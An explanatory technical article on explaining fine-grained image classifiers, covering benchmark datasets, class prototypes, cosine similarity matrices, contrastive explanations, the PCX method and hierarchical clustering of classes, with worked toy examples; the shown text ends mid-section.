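# Class prototypes and similarity structure for explaining fine-grained image classifiers

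## What is a fine-grained image classifier, and what would explain it?

Fine-grained image classification is the sorting of images into subordinate categories of one kind, such as species of bird, breeds of dog or models of car. A fine-grained classifier has to tell a Common Tern from a Forster's Tern, two seabirds that look the same to most people, whereas an ordinary classifier has to tell a bird from a bus. In *Fine-Grained Image Analysis with Deep Learning*, Wei, Song and colleagues (2021) attribute the difficulty to different classes looking much alike while images within one class vary a great deal in pose, scale and rotation.

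Most fine-grained classifiers are now deep neural networks, which return a label and a score without a reason. Two linked kinds of explanation are meant to supply the reason. The first represents each class as a vector, its class prototype, and compares the prototypes in a similarity matrix, a table with one row and one column per class. A high entry means that the network represents two classes in nearly the same way. The second takes such a pair and looks for the image regions, or the features inside the network, that raise the score of one class relative to the other. Either kind can produce a picture that looks right to an ornithologist, but it is harder to establish whether the picture accurately describes the network.

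### Birds, cars and dogs

Most papers in the field report results on CUB-200-2011, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, gathered the images from Flickr and paid crowd workers to mark 15 body parts and fill in 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the belly is a given colour. People who study explanations like this dataset because the attributes give them a list of visible traits, drawn up without reference to any network, to compare with what a network has learned. But Wah and colleagues warn of labelling errors and subjective judgements, and they note that some pairs of species, including many sparrows, are nearly indistinguishable even to expert bird watchers.

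The dataset is also small. The usual split, which *Learning to Navigate for Fine-grained Classification* (2018) follows, leaves 5,994 images for training, or about 30 per species. With so few images, a coincidence in the photographs, such as one species appearing mostly over water, can easily be mistaken for a trait of the bird. Caltech, which hosts the data, warns that some of the images also appear in ImageNet, a much larger collection often used to pretrain networks, so a network may already have been trained on part of the test set.

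Stanford Cars has 16,185 images in 196 classes, typically a model and a year, such as "2012 Tesla Model S". Biologists define bird species whether or not a photo can distinguish them, but Krause, Deng and colleagues had to create their own list of car classes for *Collecting a Large-Scale Dataset of Fine-Grained Cars*. They crawled a car website for every type made since 1990, and found that such sites list cars separately even when they differ only in the engine. So they used an automatic comparison to merge classes whose example pictures were nearly identical. This removes the worst cases, in which two classes have no visible difference for an explanation to find. *HSFM* (2026), a paper on robust classification, still uses the dataset.

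ImageNet is a general image collection, but it includes a fine-grained set of dog breeds. For the 2012 edition of the annual recognition contest built on it, the organisers replaced 90 of the 1,000 categories with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) compared a trained human annotator with GoogLeNet, the network that won in 2014, on 1,500 test images. The human made fewer errors overall, but 37% of the human's errors were fine-grained confusions, against 7% of the network's. The network was therefore already better at telling breeds apart in 2014. This matters for explanation because an untrained viewer who finds a highlighted ear convincing may not know what distinguishes the two breeds.

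Many of the errors that later models make are confusions between similar classes. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) sorted errors automatically, after allowing for images with more than one correct label. It attributed up to 88% of the errors on organisms to fine-grained confusion, compared with up to 50% on man-made objects.

### From pixels to scores

The early layers of a typical image classifier turn the image into a stack of feature maps. Each map is a coarse grid over the image, and the number in each cell measures how strongly one learned pattern appears there. ResNet50, a widely used network, ends with 2,048 such maps. The classifier then averages all the cells in each map, a step called pooling, which leaves one number per map. These numbers form the pooled feature vector $f$, which measures how much of each pattern the image contains but not where the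 pattern appears.

A final linear layer turns $f$ into one raw score, or logit, per class. For class $c$ it multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the results:

$$y_c = \sum_k w_{c,k}\, f_k + b_c$$

The offset $b_c$ is a constant that some models leave out. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. To get probabilities, it takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, a step called softmax.

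The features are the only part of this calculation that is hard to understand. In 2011, Wah and colleagues built a baseline classifier from known features, colour histograms and a standard descriptor of local edges, but it reached only 17.3% accuracy on the birds even when they gave it the true position of every body part. A deep network learns its features during training, and those features have no names.

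An invented classifier illustrates the arithmetic. It distinguishes three bird species, A, B and C, using four features (blue body, wing bar, long tail and webbed feet) and no offsets. The weights, in that order, are A = (3, 2, 0, 0), B = (3, 0, 1, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1, 3). A photograph has the feature values (4, 1, 0.5, 0), which describe a very blue bird with a wing bar, a hint of a long tail and no webbed feet. Each entry below is a feature's value times its weight.

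| Feature | Value in the image | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue body | 4 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Wing bar | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Long tail | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Webbed feet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Logit** | | **14** | **12.5** | **0.5** | **+1.5** |

The toy classifier answers A. Softmax gives A about 82%, B about 18% and C next to nothing.

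### What an explanation can be about

The columns of points are already a kind of explanation. They split each logit into shares, and the share that a method assigns to a feature is that feature's relevance. In the last layer the split is exact, because the logit is a plain sum. In earlier layers, where the network combines signals nonlinearly, there are many ways to split the logit and they give different results, which is why there are so many attribution methods.

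A heatmap attributes the score to places in the image by overlaying the photograph with colours that show where the relevance lies. The simplest version, a class activation map, undoes the pooling step. It multiplies each feature map by the class's weight for it and adds the results, giving a grid whose average is the logit, apart from the offset. The map usually leaves out the negative cells, and it doesn't show whether the network is responding to colour, texture or shape at a bright spot.

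A concept is meant to fill that gap. It is a direction or a single unit in the network's internal features that responds to something a person may be able to name, such as a striped crown. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) points out that deep networks typically have units that respond to several unrelated things at once, and training does not necessarily produce directions that match the vocabulary of a field guide.

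Norrenbrock and colleagues also separate local explanations, which concern one prediction, from global ones, which concern the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The table above is local because it describes one photograph, while the weight vector (3, 2, 0, 0) is global because it determines how every image is scored for A. An explanation of a class has to hold across all its images, and a convincing heatmap for one tern doesn't show what the network does with terns in general.

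An explanation can also come either from analysing a finished classifier, as post-hoc methods do, or from building the classifier so that its own computation is readable, for instance by limiting each class to a few features. Norrenbrock and colleagues favour the second approach, arguing that many post-hoc methods are unfaithful. They are not neutral, since they are proposing a model of this kind, but their concern is fair.

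Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the classifier computes. Plausibility is the degree to which people find the explanation believable, and an explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose a network distinguishes two gulls by the water behind them. A heatmap that highlights the water would be faithful, but people would more readily believe an unfaithful one that highlights the beak. Researchers often check faithfulness with a deletion test, in which they remove the parts that the explanation ranks highest and measure how the output changes.

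### Two things called "prototype"

The word "prototype" has two meanings in this literature. A class prototype is a vector, or a few vectors, that summarises how the model represents or recognises a whole class. Candidates include the final layer's weight vector for the class and the average feature vector of the class's training images. In ProtoPNet, a network that Chen and colleagues published in 2019, a prototype is a learned representation of a part, which the user sees as a patch of a training image. The network compares patches of a new image with these prototypes and adds up the similarities, so a class has several prototypes and none of them summarises it. Norrenbrock and colleagues cite two studies that found a gap between the similarity such networks compute and the similarity people see. That criticism concerns patches and does not automatically apply to class vectors, which have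 other problems.

Once each class is a vector, the usual way to compare two of them is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, regardless of their lengths. With the toy classifier's weights as prototypes, the similarity between A and B is 9/(√13 × √10), or about 0.79. It is 0 between A and C, and 0.1 between B and C. The similarity matrix is a grid of these values.

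A confusion matrix has the same shape but counts mistakes. The entry in row A, column B is the number of test images of A that the classifier labels B. *Fast Fine-grained Image Classification via Weakly Supervised Discriminative Localization* (2017) printed confusion matrices for the birds and the cars, and found that the classes with the most mix-ups generally shared a genus or a brand. The two terns were among its examples. The two matrices aren't interchangeable, because a pair of classes can have very similar prototypes but few mix-ups if the one feature on which they differ is reliable.

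### Why this bird rather than that one?

In the toy example, blue body supplies 12 of A's 14 points, so any method that explains A's logit correctly will rank blue body first. But blue body also gives B 12 points, so it doesn't explain why the bird is not a B.

In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), the philosopher Peter Lipton gave why-questions the form "why P rather than Q?" He called P, the event to be explained, the fact and Q, the alternative, the foil. For a classifier, the fact is the target class and the foil is the rival class. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people ask for explanations in this form even when they don't state the foil.

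Miller illustrates the point with an imaginary classifier of arthropods. Asked why an image is a spider instead of a beetle, it answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. In Miller's table of traits, flies and beetles both have six legs, two wings and compound eyes, and differ only in the number of eyes. "It has six legs" therefore explains why something is classified as a fly rather than a spider, but not why it is classified as a fly rather than a beetle. *Explainable AI* (2017) gives an everyday example. "Because he was hot" does not explain why Mr Jones opened the window rather than turning on the air conditioner, since the heat accounts for both. The same paper cites Lipton's point that a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a plain one, because the answer needs only the difference between the two cases, not every cause of either.

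Not every philosopher accepts that explanation works this way. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, reviews a dispute in which one camp holds that all scientific explanations are contrastive, another holds that none genuinely is, and a third regards the quarrel as merely verbal. For classifiers, little hangs on the outcome, because the arithmetic of softmax makes the case by itself. Add 100 to every logit and no probability changes. The ratio between the probabilities of A and B depends only on the difference between their logits:

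$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = e^{\,y_A - y_B}$$

That difference is the margin. A's logit of 14 is meaningful only in comparison with another logit, and the margin of 1.5 between A and B decides the prediction. A contrastive explanation divides this margin among the features. In the last column of the table, the wing bar adds 2 to the margin, the tail subtracts 0.5, and the blue body contributes nothing.

Deleting features shows the difference. Setting blue body to zero doesn't change the toy classifier's answer or A's margin over B, even though A's logit falls from 14 to 2. That drop seems to support the explanation that ranked blue body first. Setting the wing bar to zero lowers A's logit by only two points, to 12, but B's logit is 12.5, so the answer changes to B.

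A counterfactual explanation instead identifies a small change to the input that would alter the outcome. Here, the answer would change if the wing bar faded below 0.25. According to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people often conflate contrastive and counterfactual explanations, and the distinction is less clear when there are only two classes.

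Real networks show the same pattern, if less neatly. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that must distinguish the Blue Grosbeak from the Grandala, two blue birds that differ mainly in wing colour. The blue body raises both logits, and ordinary heatmaps for the two species are nearly identical. Each heatmap may still explain its own logit fairly. The paper concludes that the problem is what the method tries to explain, not how it explains it. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) reports much the same for the beagle and the English foxhound, where concepts common to both hounds partly cancel in the margin.

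This kind of explanation still requires choosing a foil, and the choice changes the answer. The margin between A and C is 13.5 points, of which blue body supplies 12, so blue body is the right explanation here, although it was useless against B. A photograph from CUB has 199 possible foils, most of them as uninteresting as C. The useful foils are the classes that the network comes close to treating as the same, and a similarity matrix is one way to find them, provided that its prototypes capture what the network uses.

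## How is a class turned into a prototype, and how are prototypes compared?

A trained network has several vectors that could represent a class, so computing a similarity matrix requires choosing one. The three common choices are the class's row of weights in the final layer, the average feature vector of its training images, and the average relevance vector of those images. These vectors are closely related, but they can give quite different similarities for the same pair of classes.

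### Three ways to build the vector

The weight row is the easiest prototype to obtain because it needs no images. Two classes whose rows point in nearly the same direction tend to score high on the same images. *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) used the rows to arrange a trained network's classes in a tree. *HCL-FF* (2026) adopts this procedure and calls the rows class prototypes, on the grounds that classes with similar rows are easier to confuse.

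Zhang and colleagues measured how similar the rows are on fine-grained data. For each of three datasets, they trained a linear classifier on top of the unchanged image encoder of CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures. Then they computed the cosine similarity between every pair of rows, sorted each class's values from highest to lowest, and averaged the sorted lists. Most pairs had low similarity, but a typical class had a few others with rows much like its own, and these are its obvious foils.

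The mean feature vector is instead an average of the network's features over images of the class, taken before the final layer weights them. Its weakness is that a strong feature counts in full even if the final layer gives it no weight.

A relevance vector combines the two kinds of information. One simple attribution method, input-times-gradient, multiplies each value by the rate at which the logit changes with that value. Let $A_{k,uv}$ be the cell at position $(u,v)$ of feature map $k$. The relevance of feature $k$ for class $c$ is then

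$$\nu_k = \sum_{u,v} A_{k,uv}\, \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A_{k,uv}}$$

Suppose that only average pooling and a linear layer follow these maps. Pooling divides the sum of each map by its number of cells, $Z$, and the linear layer multiplies the result by $w_{c,k}$. The gradient is therefore $w_{c,k}/Z$ in every cell, and the formula reduces to $\nu_k = w_{c,k} f_k$, which is the "points" column of the toy classifier. The weight is the same for every image, so it survives averaging:

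$$\bar{\nu}_c = w_c \odot \bar{f}_c$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. At the last layer, then, the mean relevance vector is the weight row multiplied by the mean features. In earlier layers the gradient differs from image to image, so the mean can no longer be split into these two factors.

Suppose the toy classifier's mean features are (4, 1, 0, 0) for images of A and (4, 0, 1, 0) for images of B.

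| Prototype | A | B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight row | (3, 2, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 1, 0) | 0.79 |
| Mean features | (4, 1, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 1, 0) | 0.94 |
| Mean relevance | (12, 2, 0, 0) | (12, 0, 1, 0) | 0.98 |

The blue body has both a large weight and a large value, so it dominates the product more than it dominates either factor. All three numbers are correct, but a similarity threshold of 0.9, for example, would count this pair as similar under two constructions but not the third. Comparing entries within one matrix is therefore safer than interpreting a single value.

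Each way of building a prototype also has its own bias. In many networks the final features are never negative, so the similarity between two mean feature vectors can't be below 0, and any feature that all birds share raises every entry in the similarity matrix.

Weight rows have a subtler problem. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same vector to every class's row changes the cosine similarities between rows but doesn't change the class probabilities for any image. For example, subtracting 3 from the blue-body weight of all three toy classes changes A to (0, 2, 0, 0), B to (0, 0, 1, 0) and C to (−3, 0, 1, 3). The similarity between A and B then falls from 0.79 to 0. The relevance vectors contain the weights, so their similarity also falls to 0. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, makes real weights less arbitrary because it favours the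 version in which the rows average to zero. Still, the similarity partly depends on how training happened to divide the weights between a component shared by all rows and the individual rows.

### Prototypical Concept-based Explanations

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) introduces Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), a complete method built on relevance vectors. It works on a trained classifier without retraining. Its prototypes summarise whole predictions, unlike the part prototypes of ProtoPNet and its successors, which *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) evaluates. PCX has five steps.

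1. Choose a layer, and treat each of its feature maps as one concept. Many of the paper's examples use the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, an older network, which has 512 maps.
2. For every training image of a class, compute how much each concept contributes to the class's logit. Each image now has a relevance vector with one number per concept.
3. Fit a Gaussian mixture to these vectors, which means describing them as a few overlapping clouds.
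4. Take the centre of each cloud as a prototype.
5. Compute the cosine similarity between the prototypes of different classes.

For the second step Dreyer and colleagues prefer layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method starts with the logit and passes it back through the network layer by layer, dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

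Here $z_{ij}$ is the input from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ (the activation of $i$ times the connecting weight), $z_j$ is the total input to neuron $j$, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If neuron $j$ has relevance 10 and neuron $i$ supplies 30% of $j$'s input, $i$ receives a relevance of 3 from $j$. At a linear final layer, this rule again gives the weight times the feature.

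This makes some PCX prototypes very simple. In ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, only average pooling and a linear layer follow the last block. A PCX prototype from that block is therefore the weight row times the mean features, apart from $\varepsilon$ and a rescaling that expresses the entries as percentages. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers after its last convolution, so its relevances also depend on how those layers transform the features.

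The third step models the relevance vectors $\nu$ of class $c$ with the density

$$p_c(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i, S_i)$$

Cloud $i$ has a centre $\mu_i$, a covariance matrix $S_i$ that describes its shape, and a share $\lambda_i$ of the images. The shares add up to 1. The usual fitting procedure alternates between two operations. It gives each image $n$ a degree of membership $\gamma_{ni}$ in each cloud, and then moves each centre to the weighted average of the images:

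$$\mu_i = \frac{\sum_n \gamma_{ni}\, \nu_n}{\sum_n \gamma_{ni}}$$

When the mixture has only one component, every image belongs to it fully, and its centre is the plain average. Dreyer and colleagues use one prototype per class for their similarity matrices, so each row represents a class's plain average and the mixture makes no difference.

### When one prototype is not enough

A mixture of prototypes is useful when a class contains distinct kinds of image. In many bird species, the male is colourful and the female is brown. Averaging their image vectors gives a prototype for a half-coloured bird that no photograph shows, but two prototypes can describe the sexes separately.

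Dreyer and colleagues found splits of this kind in ImageNet. For the class "hen", EfficientNet-B0 had separate prototypes for brown, white and black birds. For "bald eagle", ResNet-18's prototypes separated eagles flying over water from eagles sitting on branches. Other prototypes exposed errors in the data. "Tiger cat" had prototypes of tigers, because ImageNet's training images include tigers mislabelled as tiger cats. The prototypes for "lacewing", an insect, included a butterfly with a similar name.

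A class can also need several prototypes because the network recognises it in more than one way. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a digit classifier that had learned to use the colour of some digits and the shape of others. Clustering the heatmaps separated the images into two clear groups, one for each strategy. A single average would have mixed the valid strategy with the shortcut. The ImageNet class "carton" in PCX is a less clear-cut example. Its main prototype relied on a watermark printed across many of the pictures. When the class was split into eight prototypes, one represented pictures of cats sitting in boxes, where cat features raised the score for "carton".

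The centre of a cloud may not resemble any real image, even when a class is modelled as a mixture of clouds. *Deep Image Prototype Learning with Geometric Heat-Kernel Priors* (2026), a paper on medical images, points out that averaging often puts a centre where there is almost no data. PCX instead shows the user the nearest training image, which is useful but can have details that the prototype lacks.

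Users have to set the number of prototypes themselves, and Dreyer and colleagues list automatic selection as future work. They also warn that covariance estimates become unstable with few data points. This is a serious problem for CUB, because a covariance matrix for 512 concepts has 131,328 distinct entries and each bird species has only about 30 training images. Splitting those images among several clouds makes the estimates even less stable. The class averages in a similarity matrix need far less data, but any score that uses the shape of a cloud depends heavily on how the fitting software stabilizes the covariance estimate.

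### Comparing a new image with the prototypes

To check a new prediction, PCX computes the image's relevance vector and its log-likelihood under the mixture of the predicted class. A low value marks the prediction as unusual. PCX then assigns the image to the most likely prototype and subtracts:

$$\Delta_i = \nu - \mu_i$$

Positive entries are concepts the prediction relies on more than usual, and negative entries are concepts it relies on less. In Dreyer and colleagues' example of a pale flamingo standing in water, water was more relevant to the prediction than in the prototype, and red was less relevant. In another example, ResNet-18 correctly recognised a bald eagle hanging as an exhibit in a room, but the concepts for surroundings and yellow beak were missing.

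The difference vector helps show whether a flamingo prediction is normal, which is a different question from why the model chose this species rather than another. The toy photograph with features (4, 1, 0.5, 0) has relevances (12, 2, 0, 0) for A, which exactly match A's prototype, so it looks like an ordinary A. But its hint of a long tail reduced the margin over B by half a point. A has no weight on the tail, so the tail can't appear in A's relevance vector however long it is.

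Dreyer and colleagues suggest that users can also subtract the prototype of another class. In this example, the result is (0, 2, −1, 0), which correctly removes the blue body and ranks the wing bar first. But the −1 comes from the tail's usual contribution to B, while in this photograph the tail contributed −0.5.

### How well did the prototypes do?

Dreyer and colleagues compared prototypes built from relevances with prototypes built from activations, which are the values in the feature maps. They used VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 on ImageNet, and averaged each score over several layers. The table lists the networks in that order, and higher scores are better.

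| Test | LRP relevances | Max-pooled activations |
|---|---|---|
| Right class within an animal family (%) | 56.4 / 66.5 / 71.3 | 27.5 / 39.5 / 36.1 |
| Spotting a class from outside the group | 70.9 / 78.8 / 82.8 | 54.3 / 57.7 / 57.3 |
| Concept deletion | 12.2 / 14.2 / 7.4 | 11.9 / 12.5 / 6.3 |
| Stability | 91.7 / 90.6 / 96.1 | 99.3 / 99.2 / 99.1 |
| Sparseness | 37.1 / 36.6 / 37.0 | 7.1 / 4.9 / 9.8 |

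The first test, which the paper calls coverage, comes closest to fine-grained classification. Dreyer and colleagues took seven animal families, including terriers, cats and snakes, and drew eight classes at random from one family at a time. They built one prototype per class from half of the training images and assigned each remaining image to its most likely prototype. They repeated the draw seven times per family. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Relevances scored roughly twice as high as activations on two networks and more than two thirds higher on ResNet-18, with standard errors of at most half a point.

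The lead that relevances have in the coverage test may come partly from the choice of logit and not from a better description of the image. A relevance vector always belongs to a particular logit, so it contains information about the class that someone chose to explain, which an activation vector does not. If the toy photograph is explained as an A, its relevances are (12, 2, 0, 0), the same as A's prototype. If it is explained as a B, they are (12, 0, 0.5, 0), and the same photograph lies closest to B's prototype. The reported scores don't show how much of the lead comes from the choice of logit.

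The second experiment tests whether the likelihood can identify images from five further classes of the same family. Activations did little better than chance, which is a score of 50. Relevances did clearly better, though the same caution applies.

The gap between relevances and max-pooled activations was much smaller on concept deletion than on coverage. Dreyer and colleagues found the class prototype nearest to an image, switched off the image's concepts in order of their importance in the prototype, and recorded how the class's logit changed. If the prototype correctly identifies the important concepts, the logit should drop a lot early on. Relevances beat activations by about 3% on VGG-16, 14% on ResNet-18 and 17% on EfficientNet-B0. These differences exceed the standard errors, so they are probably not noise. However, the test measures the class's own logit, not its margin over a similar-looking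 class, so a high score wouldn't show that a prototype captures what distinguishes the two classes.

Activations score highest on stability, which measures how similar the prototypes remain when the method recomputes them from different subsets of the images. This result is less impressive than it looks because the sparseness scores show that activation prototypes are close to uniform, with all concepts about equally active. Two nearly uniform vectors always have a high cosine similarity. For the same reason, a similarity matrix of mean activations is likely to have high values everywhere, which makes close neighbours hard to spot.

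Other variants made less difference. Input-times-gradient tied with LRP on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, as Dreyer and colleagues expected, because the two methods are nearly the same in networks whose units simply set negative values to zero. On EfficientNet-B0, which uses a different kind of unit, coverage was 50.8% with input-times-gradient and 71.3% with LRP. Replacing the mixture with k-means, a simpler clustering method that ignores the shape of the clouds, lowered coverage by 0.7, 3.7 and 4.4 points on the three networks.

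Adding prototypes improved coverage and outlier detection but made the prototypes less stable and did not significantly raise faithfulness on the deletion test. Closer prototypes ranked the concepts better when Dreyer and colleagues removed only the top 10% of concepts. When they removed all the concepts in turn, a few general prototypes worked about as well as many specific ones. Several prototypes per class therefore help show what a class contains, but there is little evidence that they describe the network's computation more accurately overall.

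PCX also did well at detecting images from unrelated datasets. For networks trained on CUB, its average score was 98.0, against 92.0 for the best of three established methods. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten broad classes, one of those methods was slightly better. Detecting unrelated images is a useful safety check, but it provides little evidence about how a network distinguishes similar classes, such as two species of sparrow.

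The most substantial later use of PCX comes from the same institute. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) extended it to networks that outline floodwater and find cars in drone images. Their car detector had four prototypes: white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and a group of blurry cars. They took these from the network's first block, where features tend to respond to colours and edges, so the grouping by colour may reflect the choice of layer as much as the detector's overall strategy. Dreyer and colleagues had found that later layers generally give better scores.

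Heydari and colleagues added a comparison with deleting concepts in random order, which the original table lacks. Activations were only slightly better than random, while LRP and two gradient-based methods did better. They also describe a detector that mistook a roof window for a white car. PCX flagged the prediction because it relied unusually heavily on a concept for the side windows of white vehicles. This is a good illustration, but only one example, and the paper doesn't measure how often such warnings are correct.

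### Putting similar classes next to each other

Dreyer and colleagues discuss a similarity matrix for the first 20 ImageNet classes, based on VGG-16 prototypes from the last convolutional layer. The first seven classes are fish and the other thirteen are birds, and each group forms a block of high similarity along the diagonal. Within the bird block, the brambling and robin prototypes are 80% similar.

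The rows follow ImageNet's own numbering, which places related animals together and doesn't depend on the network. That makes the agreement more convincing than if an algorithm had arranged the rows into blocks. But fish and birds are easy to tell apart, and the matrix covers only 20 classes. Dreyer and colleagues also show a matrix for the first 40 species of CUB, again with VGG-16. CUB's numbering keeps species whose names end in the same word together, such as the three albatrosses, so related birds again tend to be near each other. The paper gives no measure of how closely the similarities follow the bird families.

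When a dataset's numbering doesn't place similar classes together, the same values look like scattered dots. The usual remedy is agglomerative clustering, which starts with each class in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until one remains. The merges form a tree, and listing the classes in the order of its branches puts similar ones side by side.

If we use weight rows as prototypes and define distance as one minus cosine similarity, the distances between the toy classes are 0.21 for A and B, 0.90 for B and C, and 1 for A and C. A and B are closest, so they merge first. The distance from this new group to C depends on a rule called the linkage. Complete linkage uses the farthest pair, which gives 1, while single linkage uses the nearest pair, which gives 0.90. With three classes, both linkages produce the same tree, but with 200 species the choice can change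 which groups form.

Wan and colleagues scaled each weight row to length 1 before clustering. *HCL-FF* does the same and uses Ward's linkage, which merges the groups that add least to the variance within groups. Ward's linkage requires ordinary straight-line distance, as *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) notes, suggesting complete linkage for anyone who wants to use cosine distance. The scaling removes most of the conflict, because for two vectors of length 1

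$$\lVert \hat{u} - \hat{v} \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, v)$$

Straight-line distance then ranks pairs exactly as cosine similarity does.

The tree doesn't fix the order of the rows, because the two branches at each merge can be swapped. This leaves $2^{n-1}$ possible orders for $n$ classes. In the toy example, A, B, C and B, A, C both fit the tree. The first is better because it puts B next to C, and B is slightly similar to C while A isn't similar to C at all. Two matrices with the same values and the same tree can therefore look different, and adjacent groups aren't necessarily similar.

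Wan and colleagues argue against using an existing taxonomy because it groups things by meaning, while a classifier may group them by appearance. In WordNet, a large hierarchy of English nouns, a bird is closer to a cat than to a plane, but birds and planes both appear against the sky. They trained classifiers to make decisions along different trees. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, accuracy was 77.1% with a tree built from the weights and 74.1% with WordNet's tree. The weight-based tree was therefore easier for a network to use, but because the experiment involved further training, it doesn't settle whether that tree describes the original classifier.

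Prototypes aren't the only route to a matrix. Alsallakh, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Classification Structure of Large-Scale Classifiers*, ran a classifier on many images and correlated the scores of every pair of classes. Two classes are similar if their scores rise and fall together. Unlike a confusion matrix, this needs neither labels nor mistakes. It is also closer to the weight-row method than it looks. For a linear final layer, the correlation between two logits is

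$$\mathrm{corr}(y_a, y_b) = \frac{w_a^\top V w_b}{\sqrt{w_a^\top V w_a}\,\sqrt{w_b^\top V w_b}}$$

where $V$ is the covariance matrix of the features over the images. If all features varied equally and independently, this would be the cosine similarity of the weight rows. Otherwise features that vary a lot count for more, and features that hardly change drop out.

Alsallakh and colleagues found that the choice of score affects which blocks are visible. Probabilities are near zero for most classes, so correlating them produces a few small groups and hides the larger structure. Correlating logits or class ranks spreads the similarities more evenly and shows groups of all sizes. With logits and complete linkage, a classifier of 365 scene types produced two large blocks, one for rooms and one for outdoor places, which matched the top level of the dataset's taxonomy.

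A tree puts each class in one place, so it can't show groups that cut across each other. In their experiment with 2,622 celebrities, the clustering first separated men from women, then formed smaller groups within each half. Actors known mainly from black-and-white pictures ended up in both halves, and their similarity appeared as a dense patch away from the diagonal. People who usually wear glasses were also similar to one another, but the clustering scattered them so widely that no block appeared. Similarity between bird species photographed over water could go unnoticed in the same way if their families lie far apart.

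Alsallakh and colleagues used fuzzy clustering, which lets a class belong to several groups at once, to find the group of people who wear glasses. When they gave the classifier pictures of the same people without glasses, the scores dropped significantly and the classifier often misidentified them.

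## Do clusters in the similarity matrix reflect what the classifier does?

A cluster in a similarity matrix implies that the classifier treats its members as alike. Alsallakh and colleagues could test this for people with glasses because they had pictures of the same people without glasses. Most published matrices come without such a test. A more basic problem is that all the weight rows share a component, which affects the similarities but not the predictions.

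### The same classifier with different clusters

Adding one vector $v$ to every class's weight row changes all the logits of an image with features $f$ by the same amount, $v \cdot f$, so the probabilities stay the same. But $v$ doesn't cancel in the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(w_a + v,\; w_b + v) = \frac{(w_a+v)\cdot(w_b+v)}{\lVert w_a+v\rVert\,\lVert w_b+v\rVert}$$

Adding a very long $v$ to every row makes the rows point in nearly the same direction, so every similarity approaches 1. Adding a shorter $v$ can rearrange the clusters, as (−3, 0, 0, 0) does in the toy classifier.

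| Measure | A and B | B and C | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, original rows | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Cosine, shifted rows | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Cosine, mean row subtracted | 0.27 | −0.74 | −0.85 |
| Straight-line distance | 2.24 | 4.24 | 4.80 |

B's nearest neighbour is A with the original rows but C with the shifted rows.

The relevances change too. In the toy photograph, the blue body's share of A's logit falls from 12 of 14 points to 0 of 2, so blue's contribution to A's logit has no fixed value. The margin between A and B stays the same because $v$ cancels in $(w_a + v) - (w_b + v)$. The wing bar adds 2 points to A's lead over B in both versions.

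One remedy is to subtract the mean weight row from every row, which removes $v$, whatever its value, and makes A and B the most similar pair again. The large negative values in the table come partly from having only three classes. Centred rows add up to zero, so if $K$ of them have equal length, their cosine similarities average $-1/(K-1)$. That is −0.5 for three classes but only −0.005 for 200. A drawback of centring is that each similarity then depends on which classes are included. If most species in the dataset were blue, the mean row would contain much of the blue-body weight, and subtracting it would make A and B look less alike. For relevance vectors, the equivalent remedy is to explain a class's logit minus the average of all the logits, which gives A and B a similarity of 0.95.

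Straight-line distance between rows is the other remedy, and it needs no centring. Apart from the offsets, the margin between two classes can't exceed the distance between their rows multiplied by the length of the feature vector, so classes whose rows are close together must have similar logits. However, a class with unusually large weights will be far from every other class.

### How large is the shared component in practice?

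Weight decay works against the shared component. If $m$ is the mean row, the sum of squared weights that weight decay penalises splits into two parts:

$$\sum_c \lVert w_c\rVert^2 = K\lVert m\rVert^2 + \sum_c \lVert w_c - m\rVert^2$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences $w_c - m$, so training can shrink $m$ to zero without changing a single prediction.

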